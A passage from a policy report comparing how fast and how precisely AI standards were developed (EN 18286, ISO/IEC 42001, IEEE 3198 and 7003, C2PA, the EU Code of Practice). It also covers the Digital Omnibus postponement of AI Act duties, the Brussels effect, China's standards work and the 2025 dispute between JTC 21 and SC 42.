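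EN 18286 was therefore developed about as quickly as ISO/IEC 42001, and probably more quickly in the final stages. But the European drafters had an advantage because they could reuse clauses from the international text. A Commission request and a project approval are also not quite equivalent starting points, so a difference of two months means little.

Supporters of the critique could fairly count the early start as an advantage of industry-led work. SC 42 could begin in 2018 because it did not need a law, and a company looking for guidance in early 2024 could buy ISO/IEC 42001 but had no European equivalent. The EU could not have matched this early start by drafting faster, because the Commission proposed the AI Act only in April 2021 and could not order standards for legal duties that nobody had written.

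The Commission's final review accounts for little of the difference. The Commission cited EN 18286 three months after CEN and CENELEC approved it, and the whole process took 41 months. The long wait for citation that people worried about in 2022 did not happen in this case. But officials had also commented on earlier drafts, and dealing with those comments may have taken time that the dates don't show.

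The system for certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001 was also incomplete when the standard was published. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for the auditors who do the certifying, followed in 2025. CEPA reports that the UK's accreditation service authorised its first certification body under the scheme in January 2026, 25 months after ISO/IEC 42001 came out.

Even adopting the international text in Europe took a while. According to SIST's *Information technology* (2026), a Slovenian catalogue entry, comments on the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 closed in February 2026 and the Slovenian edition came out in May. The European edition still gives no presumption of conformity.

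The critique is more accurate about bias. IEEE published both of its bias standards in the first half of 2025, while JTC 21's was still a draft in November 2026, 42 months after the Commission's first request. IEEE 3198 took 31 months. IEEE 7003 took seven years, according to Horizon, and the European standard would take that long only if it were finished in 2030. For now, though, a company that wants a finished standard on bias has to use one from outside the AI Act's set.

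### How detailed the texts are

The next table separates texts that set a measurable requirement from those that require a process and those that only give advice. The last column shows what the company behind the CV-ranking tool would get from each.

| Text | Main type | Use for the CV-ranking company |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA | Measurable requirements | None for ranking applicants, but exact rules for signing and checking files |
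| IEEE 3198 | Measurement method | Formulas and test procedures for several definitions of fairness |
| IEEE 7003 | Process | A "Bias Profile" to guide work on bias throughout the tool's development |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | A system for managing AI across the company |
| EN 18286 | Process, with some fixed limits | Duties for each product, including deadlines for reporting serious incidents |
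| EU Code of Practice | Process, with some fixed limits | No direct duties, but its supplier's language model may be covered |
| NIST framework | Advice | A recommendation to evaluate fairness and record the results |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Advice | Guidance on assessing how the tool affects applicants |
| HUDERIA | Advice | A method for assessing harm to applicants' rights |

C2PA, a technical specification, is the most exact of these texts. When someone creates or edits a photo, software that follows the specification attaches a cryptographically signed record of what happened. The record contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Anyone can later recalculate the hash, and if the photo has changed since the record was signed, the new hash won't match the recorded one.

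C2PA needs this precision because a camera, an editing program and a website all have to read the same record. But the check only shows whether the signed record still matches the file, not whether the photo gives an honest picture of an event. The specification covers the first question in detail, because engineers can settle it with a calculation, and leaves the second, harder one to people.

IEEE 3198 shows that a standards group can also be specific about fairness. According to IEEE, it sets out the widely used definitions of fairness in machine learning, the corresponding measures, how to calculate them, and the test conditions. The CV-ranking company could use such a standard to calculate its tool's error rates and selection rates.

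The description of IEEE 3198 mentions no pass mark and no rule for choosing between the definitions. In the earlier example of the 100 men and 100 women, the company would get two correctly calculated figures that support different conclusions. Still, a rule on how to calculate them would help an authority compare tools from different providers, even if the rule didn't establish which result was acceptable.

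IEEE says its 7003 standard instead centres on the Bias Profile and distinguishes "productive bias" from harmful bias. The distinction makes sense because a ranking tool has to favour some applicants over others. A preference for relevant qualifications is productive and a preference for men is harmful, but a preference for uninterrupted careers could be either. That depends on the job and the reasons for the gaps, so a general process cannot settle it in advance.

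**General frameworks.** The NIST framework groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", it recommends that organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but it lets them choose the metrics. A company that barely follows this advice could describe its work in much the same words as one that follows it carefully, because NIST offers no official certification.

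The EU's Code of Practice is more specific in places. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. For the most advanced models, companies must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further risks. But discrimination is not one of the four, so the text the EU produced fastest treats a central rights issue less strictly than some safety issues.

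HUDERIA is a method for assessing the impact of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024, more than two years after the Alan Turing Institute published a detailed proposal for it.

The method has four parts. The CV-ranking company would first examine the tool's context to find possible risks to rights, and identify the people the tool might affect. It would then involve those people, assess the risks in more detail, and draw up a plan to reduce them. It would judge each harm by how serious it is, how many people it affects, whether it is reversible and how likely it is. A lost job could score highly on several of these.

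HUDERIA gives the company better questions than a general instruction to "consider fundamental rights". But it is voluntary and sets no limit beyond which a company must withdraw a tool.

ISO/IEC 42005, which SC 42 published in May 2025, covers similar topics but is not based on human rights law. It gives organisations guidance, but no requirements, on when to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society, what to record and whom to involve.

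The level of detail seems to depend more on the subject than on who writes the text. Company experts were exact about file signatures but wrote a general process for managing AI. The EU's drafters were more specific about reporting deadlines than about acceptable bias. IEEE 3198 is the best evidence that drafters can be more specific about discrimination, at least about how to measure it. JTC 21's draft bias standard also contains measures, so a fair comparison isn't possible until the text is final.

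### Why the comparison is not a fair race

The legal effect of a harmonised standard makes agreement both more important and harder to reach. Because competitors can gain the presumption of conformity by following the standard, a provider that dislikes it has much more reason to fight over its wording than it would with C2PA, which companies can ignore. Civil society groups have the same reason to object when a draft looks weak.

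In slides from November 2025, Hallensleben (2025) describes standardisation as producing both a set of documents and a consensus among everyone with a stake in them, which gives the documents their legitimacy. A company can publish a specification without that consensus. If JTC 21 did the same, it would save time but lose one of the main justifications for letting private bodies write standards that support the law.

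Mueller and Yoo recognise this conflict between speed and legitimacy. They describe a standards group in which civil society makes up 15% of the participants and mostly opposes a proposal. Under the usual definition of consensus, the group could still approve it. Requiring consensus within each type of participant would protect the minority, but would also let any one type delay the work. They also warn that beyond a certain point, more participants add little legitimacy and a lot of delay.

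The two kinds of standard also share contributors. Microsoft, for example, helped found C2PA and has employees in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes an Oracle executive who wrote that the company was proud to be "at the forefront" of AI standardisation. If the same companies help to write both kinds of standard, their expertise cannot explain why one kind is finished sooner.

Their incentives may explain more. Hallensleben notes that standards experts are used to choosing their own subjects and working at their own pace, but the Commission gives them a list and a deadline. Hennessy and Mügge add that the Commission has been unusually active in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. That could slow the experts down, or keep them from writing a text the Commission would later reject.

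The Code of Practice shows how much faster a public process can be without the usual consensus rules. The AI Act required the code by 2 May 2025, and the experts finished it about ten weeks late. They were writing for the few companies that develop general-purpose models, and signing was voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The code also has a weaker legal effect than harmonised standards because it gives no presumption of conformity, although the European Commission presents it as a comparable practical tool. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council used the Digital Omnibus to remove the Commission's power to approve the code through an implementing act, citing its limited legal effect. Companies can still rely on the code to show they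 meet their duties if the EU has assessed it as adequate.

Companies may still influence rules when a public body leads the drafting. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Flores Moleón, 2026) compares the code with the AI Act and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. It finds that technology companies have a growing role as partners in regulation and warns that they could capture the process. The code therefore shows that public drafting can be fast, but it is weak evidence that such drafting can avoid company influence.

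### When speed does harm

A standard can also come too early. Mueller and Yoo describe the competition over internet standards in the late 1980s and early 1990s. ISO planned a complete set of network standards in advance, with the support of many governments, but the result was too complicated. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers, approved standards only after testing working versions, and its protocols became the basis of the internet.

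This history supports the case for industry-led standards in one respect, because the IETF won without a government mandate. But it won by testing first, and ISO lost partly because it tried to standardise a technology before engineers knew what worked. JTC 21 faces a similar risk. Hallensleben lists standardising "at the frontier of research" among the committee's challenges, and the AI Act's deadlines leave it little freedom to wait for the research.

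Companies can correct mistakes more easily in a voluntary specification. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data. The first version had no general framework for controlling who may use those connections, but a new version added one four months later. Software developers could tolerate that gap, or add their own protection, because no legal duty depended on the protocol.

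A gap in a cited bias standard would be more serious, because providers could rely on the faulty test until the Commission restricted or withdrew the citation. A slower process helps if drafters use the time to find such faults. But MLex's *EU's AI standard setters face hard balancing act with disappointment in sight* reports that drafters have had to weigh which legal duties they can cover against further delay. The EU's standards could end up both late and incomplete.

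### How the delay changed the law

The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed those for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that the late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also blame the lack of common specifications and guidance, and member states' delays in setting up their authorities, so the standards bodies were only partly responsible.

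The Commission had earlier proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with the same two dates as the latest possible start. Legislators kept the dates but dropped the link to standards. Companies now know when the duties begin, and a late standard no longer changes the date unless legislators amend the Act again.

### Arguments for the postponement

Smith points out that complying without harmonised standards is more complex and expensive. The CV-ranking company might pay lawyers and engineers to design a bias test in 2026, then pay them again to replace it when the European standard comes out. Authorities in different countries might also interpret the same article differently. Small providers, unlike large ones, probably can't afford several legal opinions.

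Companies also need time to apply a standard once it is finished. The German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute interviewed 23 AI providers, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. *Making digital regulation work* reports that their study found the schedule unrealistic for most organisations, especially small ones. The two groups still expected most standards by early 2026, so the real schedule would have been worse. Both have an interest in lighter deadlines, since one represents AI companies and the other belongs to an investor in them, but companies still cannot apply a standard before it exists.

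The delay in setting up national authorities strengthens the case for postponing the duties. A company that wanted to comply in August 2026 might have had no national office to answer its questions, and a rejected applicant might have had nowhere to complain under the Act. Even if the duties had started on time, applicants would not have had the full protection legislators intended.

### Arguments against it

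The postponement leaves people without the Act's protection for longer. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that while official standards are missing, providers decide for themselves what adequate accuracy or human review means. Their internal documents may then influence how courts and regulators understand the law. The people affected by the systems bear most of the harm, and usually don't know that the provider set the standard applied to them.

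The article gives the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of what can happen without outside benchmarks. The tax administration used an algorithm to look for fraud, wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and disproportionately targeted parents with immigrant backgrounds. There was no published standard for acceptable error rates or adequate human review, which could have forced an earlier correction.

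This argument doesn't fully settle the question of timing. If the duties had started in August 2026, providers would still have had to write their own definitions, but they would also have had to document them and defend them to an authority. The delay postpones that obligation under the AI Act until December 2027, although equality and data protection law still apply.

A grace period will exempt some systems from the requirements for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The CV-ranking company could launch a tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Software companies usually update their products, which limits the advantage, but they still benefit from launching early and putting off major improvements.

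Many of the experts who write the standards work for companies that benefit when the duties start later, so postponing a law because its standards are late gives these companies less reason to hurry next time. There is no public evidence that any of the experts slowed the work to delay the duties. The fixed dates reduce the incentive to delay compared with the Commission's proposal, but legislators have now shown that they are willing to move such dates.

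Legislators could also have helped companies through narrower measures that did not require a general delay, such as two in the Digital Omnibus. It lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified approach to quality management, which the Act had reserved for the very smallest. It also brings forward the permission to use sensitive personal data for bias checks, so the CV-ranking company can begin testing before it has to.

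The case for postponing the duties on data and accuracy is strong, because companies need methods that JTC 21 has not finished. It is weaker for duties that a provider can meet without a technical standard. For example, the CV-ranking company can already tell employers which jobs its tool handles badly and let recruiters overturn a ranking. Legislators could have started some of those duties in 2026 and given companies more time for the rest, but they postponed them all.

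## Effects on standards and policy outside the EU

Harmonised AI standards have legal effect only under the AI Act, but they could change how people make and regulate AI outside the EU. Companies might apply them to everything they sell, other countries might copy them, or ISO/IEC might include their content in a standard. By early December 2026 there was little evidence of any of this. EN 18286 had been available for only four months, and its one documented adoption outside the EU, in the United Kingdom, resulted from CEN's membership rules.

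| Route | Evidence that would show it | Found by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies apply the standard worldwide | Contracts, certificates or product documents that use it for customers outside the EU | No documented case |
| Other countries copy it | A law or national standard that cites a JTC 21 text or reproduces its clauses | A British edition of EN 18286 |
| It shapes an ISO/IEC text | Clauses that SC 42 took from a European draft or changed to suit the AI Act | Joint projects, but no clause with a proven European origin |

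A close resemblance between two standards would not prove that one was copied from the other. If a Canadian standard on quality management looked like EN 18286, the shared wording might come from ISO/IEC 42001. Proof would require the drafting history, or a clause in the Canadian standard that makes sense only under the AI Act.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way the size of the EU's market spreads EU rules worldwide. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, distinguishes two forms. In the "de facto" form, companies follow the EU rule everywhere because that is easier than treating the EU separately. In the "de jure" form, other governments use the EU law as a model for their own. The best-known digital example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide,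 and it inspired laws in California in 2018 and Brazil in 2020.

The effect depends on the EU having a large market, the expertise to regulate it and a preference for strict rules. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules by moving their business elsewhere, and must find it expensive to separate their EU products from the rest.

That last condition is doubtful for the CV-ranking tool. Employers in Germany and Canada recruit in different languages and under different laws, so the company probably already sells them different versions and could run a European bias test on the German one only. Its quality management system is harder to split, because the same engineers write the test plans, handle complaints and record changes for every version. EN 18286 is therefore more likely to spread through companies than a standard for the product itself. But it has a strong competitor in ISO/IEC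 42001, which many large technology companies already use and which customers outside the EU are more likely to know.

### Copying the procedures without the protection

Some critics think a successful Brussels effect could do harm. Almada and Radu, in a 2024 article summarised by Crum, accept that the AI Act may become a global standard. But they object that it tries to protect fundamental rights with the methods of product safety law, which are too limited for the purpose. Countries that copied the Act would then copy an approach that fails to protect rights and might even help to undermine them.

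In the EU, a rejected job applicant can still rely on equality law where the product rules fall short. Another country could copy the risk assessments, test plans and declarations of conformity without having comparable equality law. A company there could then show the authorities that its paperwork was in order, and a rejected applicant would have no other remedy. The EU might also find it harder to promote stronger protection abroad, since governments could answer that they already followed the European model.

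EN 18286 gives this argument some support. The October 2025 draft defines quality as meeting legal requirements, so the standard would require less in a country with weak laws. Naderi and colleagues found that parts of the standard also lose their meaning without the Act's duties.

The draft on risk management fits the argument less well. A country that adopted it would at least require companies to look for harm to rights, even if each company set its own limits. Almada and Radu wrote before these drafts were available. They may also be too pessimistic about countries with no rules on recruitment software, where even an imperfect procedure could help applicants.

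### Regulators learning from one another

Crum expects the EU to have less influence than the Brussels effect would predict, and to learn more from others. This view draws on "experimentalist governance", a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this theory, independent regulators face the same problem without knowing the best solution. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems to work. Their rules may become more alike over time, or stay different where circumstances differ.

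Crum gives two main reasons why this suits AI. First, regulators understand the risks of AI less well than those of earlier digital technologies. They could build on older law when they wrote rules on online privacy or defamation, but they have much less to go on for AI, whose effects are wide and uncertain. Second, the AI Act is largely procedural and leaves many questions open, so other countries have fewer finished rules to adopt.

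A few large companies dominate most internet services, so they can change the whole industry by following an EU rule everywhere. Crum doubts that AI will necessarily become as concentrated. AI companies also have more reason to welcome regulation than internet companies do, because customers may not trust AI products without it.

The standards support part of this account. JTC 21 reused clauses from ISO/IEC 42001 in EN 18286 and relies on an international text for logging, which shows that the EU has learned from others. There is less evidence that regulators elsewhere have learned from JTC 21, whose drafts are mostly confidential and unfinished.

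Politics may also hinder mutual learning. Crum notes that at the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a statement on AI that China and every EU country supported. The US government has since pushed back against EU digital rules, and China's interest in working with other regulators seems to have fallen after DeepSeek's success. In August 2025, Crum considered it too early to measure the Act's influence, and it is still too early because only one of the main standards is in force.

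### The United Kingdom and other adopters

BSI remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit. If a standard passes when the votes of all 34 CEN members are counted, BSI normally has to publish it, even if it voted against the text. BSI cannot block an AI Act standard that EU countries want.

Peter Brown, a standards consultant, describes a dilemma for the United Kingdom in an opinion piece for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group. The UK wants access to the EU market but is also an important participant in international standardisation. If European and international standards diverge, British experts will have to support both.

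BSI's edition of EN 18286 is weak evidence for the Brussels effect, because BSI did not choose the text over an alternative. A British company that sells its recruitment software only in Britain has no AI Act duties and gains no presumption of conformity from the standard. The evidence would be stronger if a British regulator or a large public employer began to ask suppliers to follow EN 18286.

In 2026, no standards body outside the CEN and CENELEC membership is known to have adopted or cited a JTC 21 text. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, since each country publishes its own catalogue. Most of the European texts are also not yet final.

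European officials and experts have been promoting the work abroad. A study group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, received slides on the European AI standards in December 2025 (ITU, *CEN/CENELEC presentations*, 2025). Observers from Japan and Canada attended JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen that November, according to ETUC. People outside the EU are therefore following the work, but they may only want to know what their exporters will face.

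### China's approach

China also writes its own AI standards, under much closer state direction. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), written by a European standards expert posted to China, describes a national committee that takes its main guidance from the industry ministry. In 2024 the ministry called for at least 50 new national and sector standards by 2026. By December 2025 the planned programme included 344 standards, 64 more than in July.

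China is also active internationally. More than 100 Chinese experts take part in SC 42. They convene its groups on data and on computing methods, have led work on six published standards, and are leading work on five more.

China adapts the international texts it helps to write. Its 2025 standard on AI risk management follows an ISO/IEC document in describing the process, but adds its own model for grading risks. Chinese experts also lead an international project on the risks of generative AI, and contributors from Alibaba Cloud have drafted a Chinese standard on the same subject. The draft would borrow the international project's framework but change most of the technical content. SESEC reports that many Chinese experts wanted to publish the Chinese standard before the international text to gain a first-mover advantage.

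China and the EU both take what they can use from ISO and IEC, write the rest themselves and use voluntary standards to support their laws. In December 2025, for example, China published three standards on large AI models to support its rules on generative AI. The Chinese standards committee says that some of its guidance documents may later become mandatory standards, whereas the EU's harmonised standards remain voluntary.

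The borrowing SESEC describes comes from ISO and IEC. In July 2026 JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, met Chinese standards bodies at a conference in Shanghai, where they discussed possible cooperation on AI governance and testing. CEN-CENELEC (2026) mentions no agreement to adopt each other's standards.

Brown thinks China would sometimes like to imitate the EU's strategy and use its arguments to defend Chinese standards. If the EU may depart from an international text because it doesn't fit European law, China can make the same argument about Chinese law. In that case, the EU's practice of writing its own standards would spread without its protection of rights.

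### How European work can shape an international standard

Joint projects give European experts a chance to influence an international text before ISO and IEC finish it, by asking for changes that the AI Act requires.

The finished standard may not show this influence. When ISO and CEN develop a harmonised standard together, the draft includes Annex ZA, which links it to EU law. ANSI, the American standards body, says that ISO removes the annex before publishing its own version. A clause written for the AI Act could therefore end up in a standard used in Japan or Brazil with no sign of its origin. Outsiders would have to compare successive drafts to trace it.

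International standards can also influence European ones. ISO/IEC 12792 is an international list of the facts that AI providers can disclose about their systems. In September 2025, ETUC expected it to influence JTC 21's work. An Austrian expert edited the standard, so if European drafters reuse it, it would be hard to say which side had influenced the other.

SC 42 is also preparing guidance on human oversight and AI incident reporting, both of which the AI Act regulates. Governments outside the EU worry about the same subjects, so the overlap doesn't show that the Act prompted the work.

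Europeans cannot control the outcome in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee has 49 participating countries, 26 observing countries, and more than 800 experts. Its chair and secretariat are American.

### The dispute of October 2025

ETUC reported in 2024 that European and international experts were already working separately on some subjects. The argument in October 2025 began after CEN and CENELEC decided to let JTC 21 skip some of the usual steps.

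| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By September 2024 | JTC 21 declines to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the European context |
| By September 2025 | JTC 21 agrees to join ISO-led work on AI and functional safety, and supports adopting ISO/IEC 42001 by 21 votes to none, with five abstentions |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC approve the shortcut |
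| 20–24 October 2025 | SC 42 meets in Sydney |
| 27 October 2025 | News breaks that SC 42 has refused to develop two standards in parallel with the Europeans |
| 10–11 November 2025 | American and European standards bodies meet in Washington |
| 18–21 November 2025 | JTC 21 meets in Copenhagen |

Bertuzzi (2025) reported the refusal for the news service MLex in *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout*, describing the two standards as key to the AI Act and linking the decision to the European suspension of the consensus process. The United States and others also opposed CEN's leadership. The dates suggest that SC 42 made the decision in Sydney.

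It is uncertain which two standards were involved. They could be the drafts on bias and datasets, because the shortcut covered both, or two drafts on computer vision, because a month earlier ETUC had described work in that field as a joint project with ISO. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed all four as purely European texts.

The European Commission explains that in a parallel project, the leading committee, international or European, prepares the draft. Under CEN's lead, American companies would therefore have depended on a text prepared in JTC 21, where their national body has no vote. After the shortcut, a small group of European experts might have written much of that text.

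### What the participants wanted

Brown's article gives the fullest public account of the positions. American participants supported the pause in joint work and saw the shortcut as evidence that the EU cared more about controlling its own rules than about making them compatible with those of other countries.

This objection also reflects a different view of how standards and laws should fit together. In a March submission to the US government, ANSI (2025) said that private-sector processes produce standards that meet market needs. Where regulation is necessary, officials can then write an existing standard into it. A 1995 law directs US agencies to use such standards wherever possible. The EU instead passes the law first and then orders standards to fit it. Someone used to the American system would think that weakening consensus to meet a legislator's deadline removes the main reason to trust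 the standard.

The United States also had more practical interests, since it has a leading role in SC 42 and its technology companies would rather comply with one international standard than with a separate European one.

Some European experts feared that stopping joint work would waste years of effort and leave companies waiting even longer, while others supported the pause because it would make it easier to keep the standards consistent with EU law. Brown reports that ISO and IEC officials warned privately that the European decision undermined the legitimacy of texts the two sides had already written together. Standards agencies in Asia saw an opportunity to promote their own frameworks.

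Many people also complained that Europeans get "two bites at the cherry". France, for example, can vote on an AI standard in SC 42 and again in CEN. Canada can vote only in SC 42, even though Canadian companies that sell in the EU have to deal with the European text. The complaint is fair for joint projects but weaker for harmonised standards, which support a law that applies in France and not in Canada.

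Brown, a critic of the Commission, relies on unnamed sources and exaggerates in saying that CEN and CENELEC abandoned consensus. National bodies kept their vote in the public enquiry. But SC 42 had good reason to object to the small drafting group, which would have left experts from other continents with little influence over a text that was supposed to be theirs too.

Hennessy and Mügge warn that the EU could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation by using its powers over standards bodies too freely. SC 42's refusal shows what that damage might look like, although CEN and CENELEC took the October decision themselves.

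### How the dispute ended

There is no known public account of a settlement. Two weeks after the news broke, the leaders of ANSI and the European standards bodies discussed AI in Washington, with government representatives present. CEN-CENELEC's *ANSI and European Standards Organization Leaders Discuss Strategic Approach to International Cooperation* (2025) doesn't mention the dispute. It quotes the acting head of CEN and CENELEC calling the talks a good example of partnership in promoting ISO and IEC standards.

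According to ETUC, the two sides were still working together in December 2025 on projects led by ISO and IEC, which covered logging, testing language-processing systems and classifying AI methods. The European enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 had also opened in November, as planned.

Brown had outlined three possible outcomes: a reconciliation, a separate set of European standards, or limited cooperation under tighter Commission supervision. The result looks most like limited cooperation, since joint work continued under international leadership while the texts most closely tied to the AI Act stayed European. JTC 21 had already chosen that division for risk management in 2024, so the dispute probably confirmed an existing trend more than it started a new one.

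The CV-ranking company will therefore have no single bias standard that serves both its European and Canadian customers in the near future. If SC 42 later writes its own bias standard, the company may have to measure the same tool for bias in two ways.

### World Trade Organization rules

Brown also argues that standards written without open consensus could conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) guidance. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must base their mandatory technical rules on international standards where these exist or are nearly finished, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

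A code of practice attached to the agreement sets a similar rule for standards bodies and expressly allows them to depart from an international text that gives insufficient protection. Under the code, they should also avoid duplicating each other's work, as ANSI pointed out in a response to an earlier CEN-CENELEC paper.

Suppose Canada complained that EN 18286 disadvantages Canadian companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001. The EU could reply that the international standard doesn't cover reporting serious incidents to authorities and lets a company judge risk by its own objectives. This defence is strong because the gaps concern the protection of people. The EU would have more trouble defending a purely European format for timestamps in logs, since an international one would protect people just as well.

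The shortcut could also conflict with the code's rules on comments. The code requires standards bodies to allow at least 60 days for comments and to take them into account as they continue work on the standard. The European enquiry meets the first requirement because it lasts 12 weeks. But if JTC 21 published a draft straight after the enquiry and left every comment for the next edition, other countries could object with some justification. EN 18286 probably avoids the problem, because JTC 21 appears to have revised it before the final vote.

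It is also unclear what these rules cover, because the agreement applies to goods, and a recruitment tool that employers use over the internet may count as a service.

Countries also disagree about what makes a standard international. EU law reserves the term for standards from ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. ANSI says the United States looks instead at whether the drafters followed WTO principles, which include openness and consensus. By that test, IEEE's standard on measuring fairness might count as international, and the EU would have to explain why JTC 21 was writing its own.

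### Who can take part in ISO and IEC

Moving more of the work to ISO and IEC would suit exporters, but it would probably weaken the organisations that represent workers and consumers. Their legal right to representation in CEN and CENELEC does not extend to ISO or IEC, where they usually have to join a national delegation or get partner status.

SC 42 reports more than 85 liaisons in its business plan, but many of these are other technical committees, so the total is a poor measure of how many represent the public. It also reports that developing countries make up more than a third of its members. In 2025, after a Canadian proposal to make participation easier, it surveyed its members on how they bring in new experts. These efforts help more countries take part, but a country's delegation may still consist mainly of company experts.

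Distance is another obstacle. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter on AI standards could attend the Sydney meeting in person, so they relied on the meeting's documents. A month later, trade unions, consumer groups, equality bodies and a children's rights organisation attended JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen. About half of the participants in SC 42's plenaries join online, which reduces the disadvantage, but they miss the corridor conversations where delegates often work out a compromise.

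Even in Europe, these organisations struggle. In slides from a January 2026 event, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC pointed out that it would need an expert in each of the 34 national bodies to influence the votes, and it does not have that many. ETUC can submit a formal opinion on a draft, but it described this right as having "limited teeth".

A trade union that wants the bias standard to require a separate check on older women has a much better chance in JTC 21 than in SC 42, where it would have to persuade delegations from 49 countries, many of which have no equivalent of the AI Act. But a check that it wins in JTC 21 may protect applicants only in Europe.
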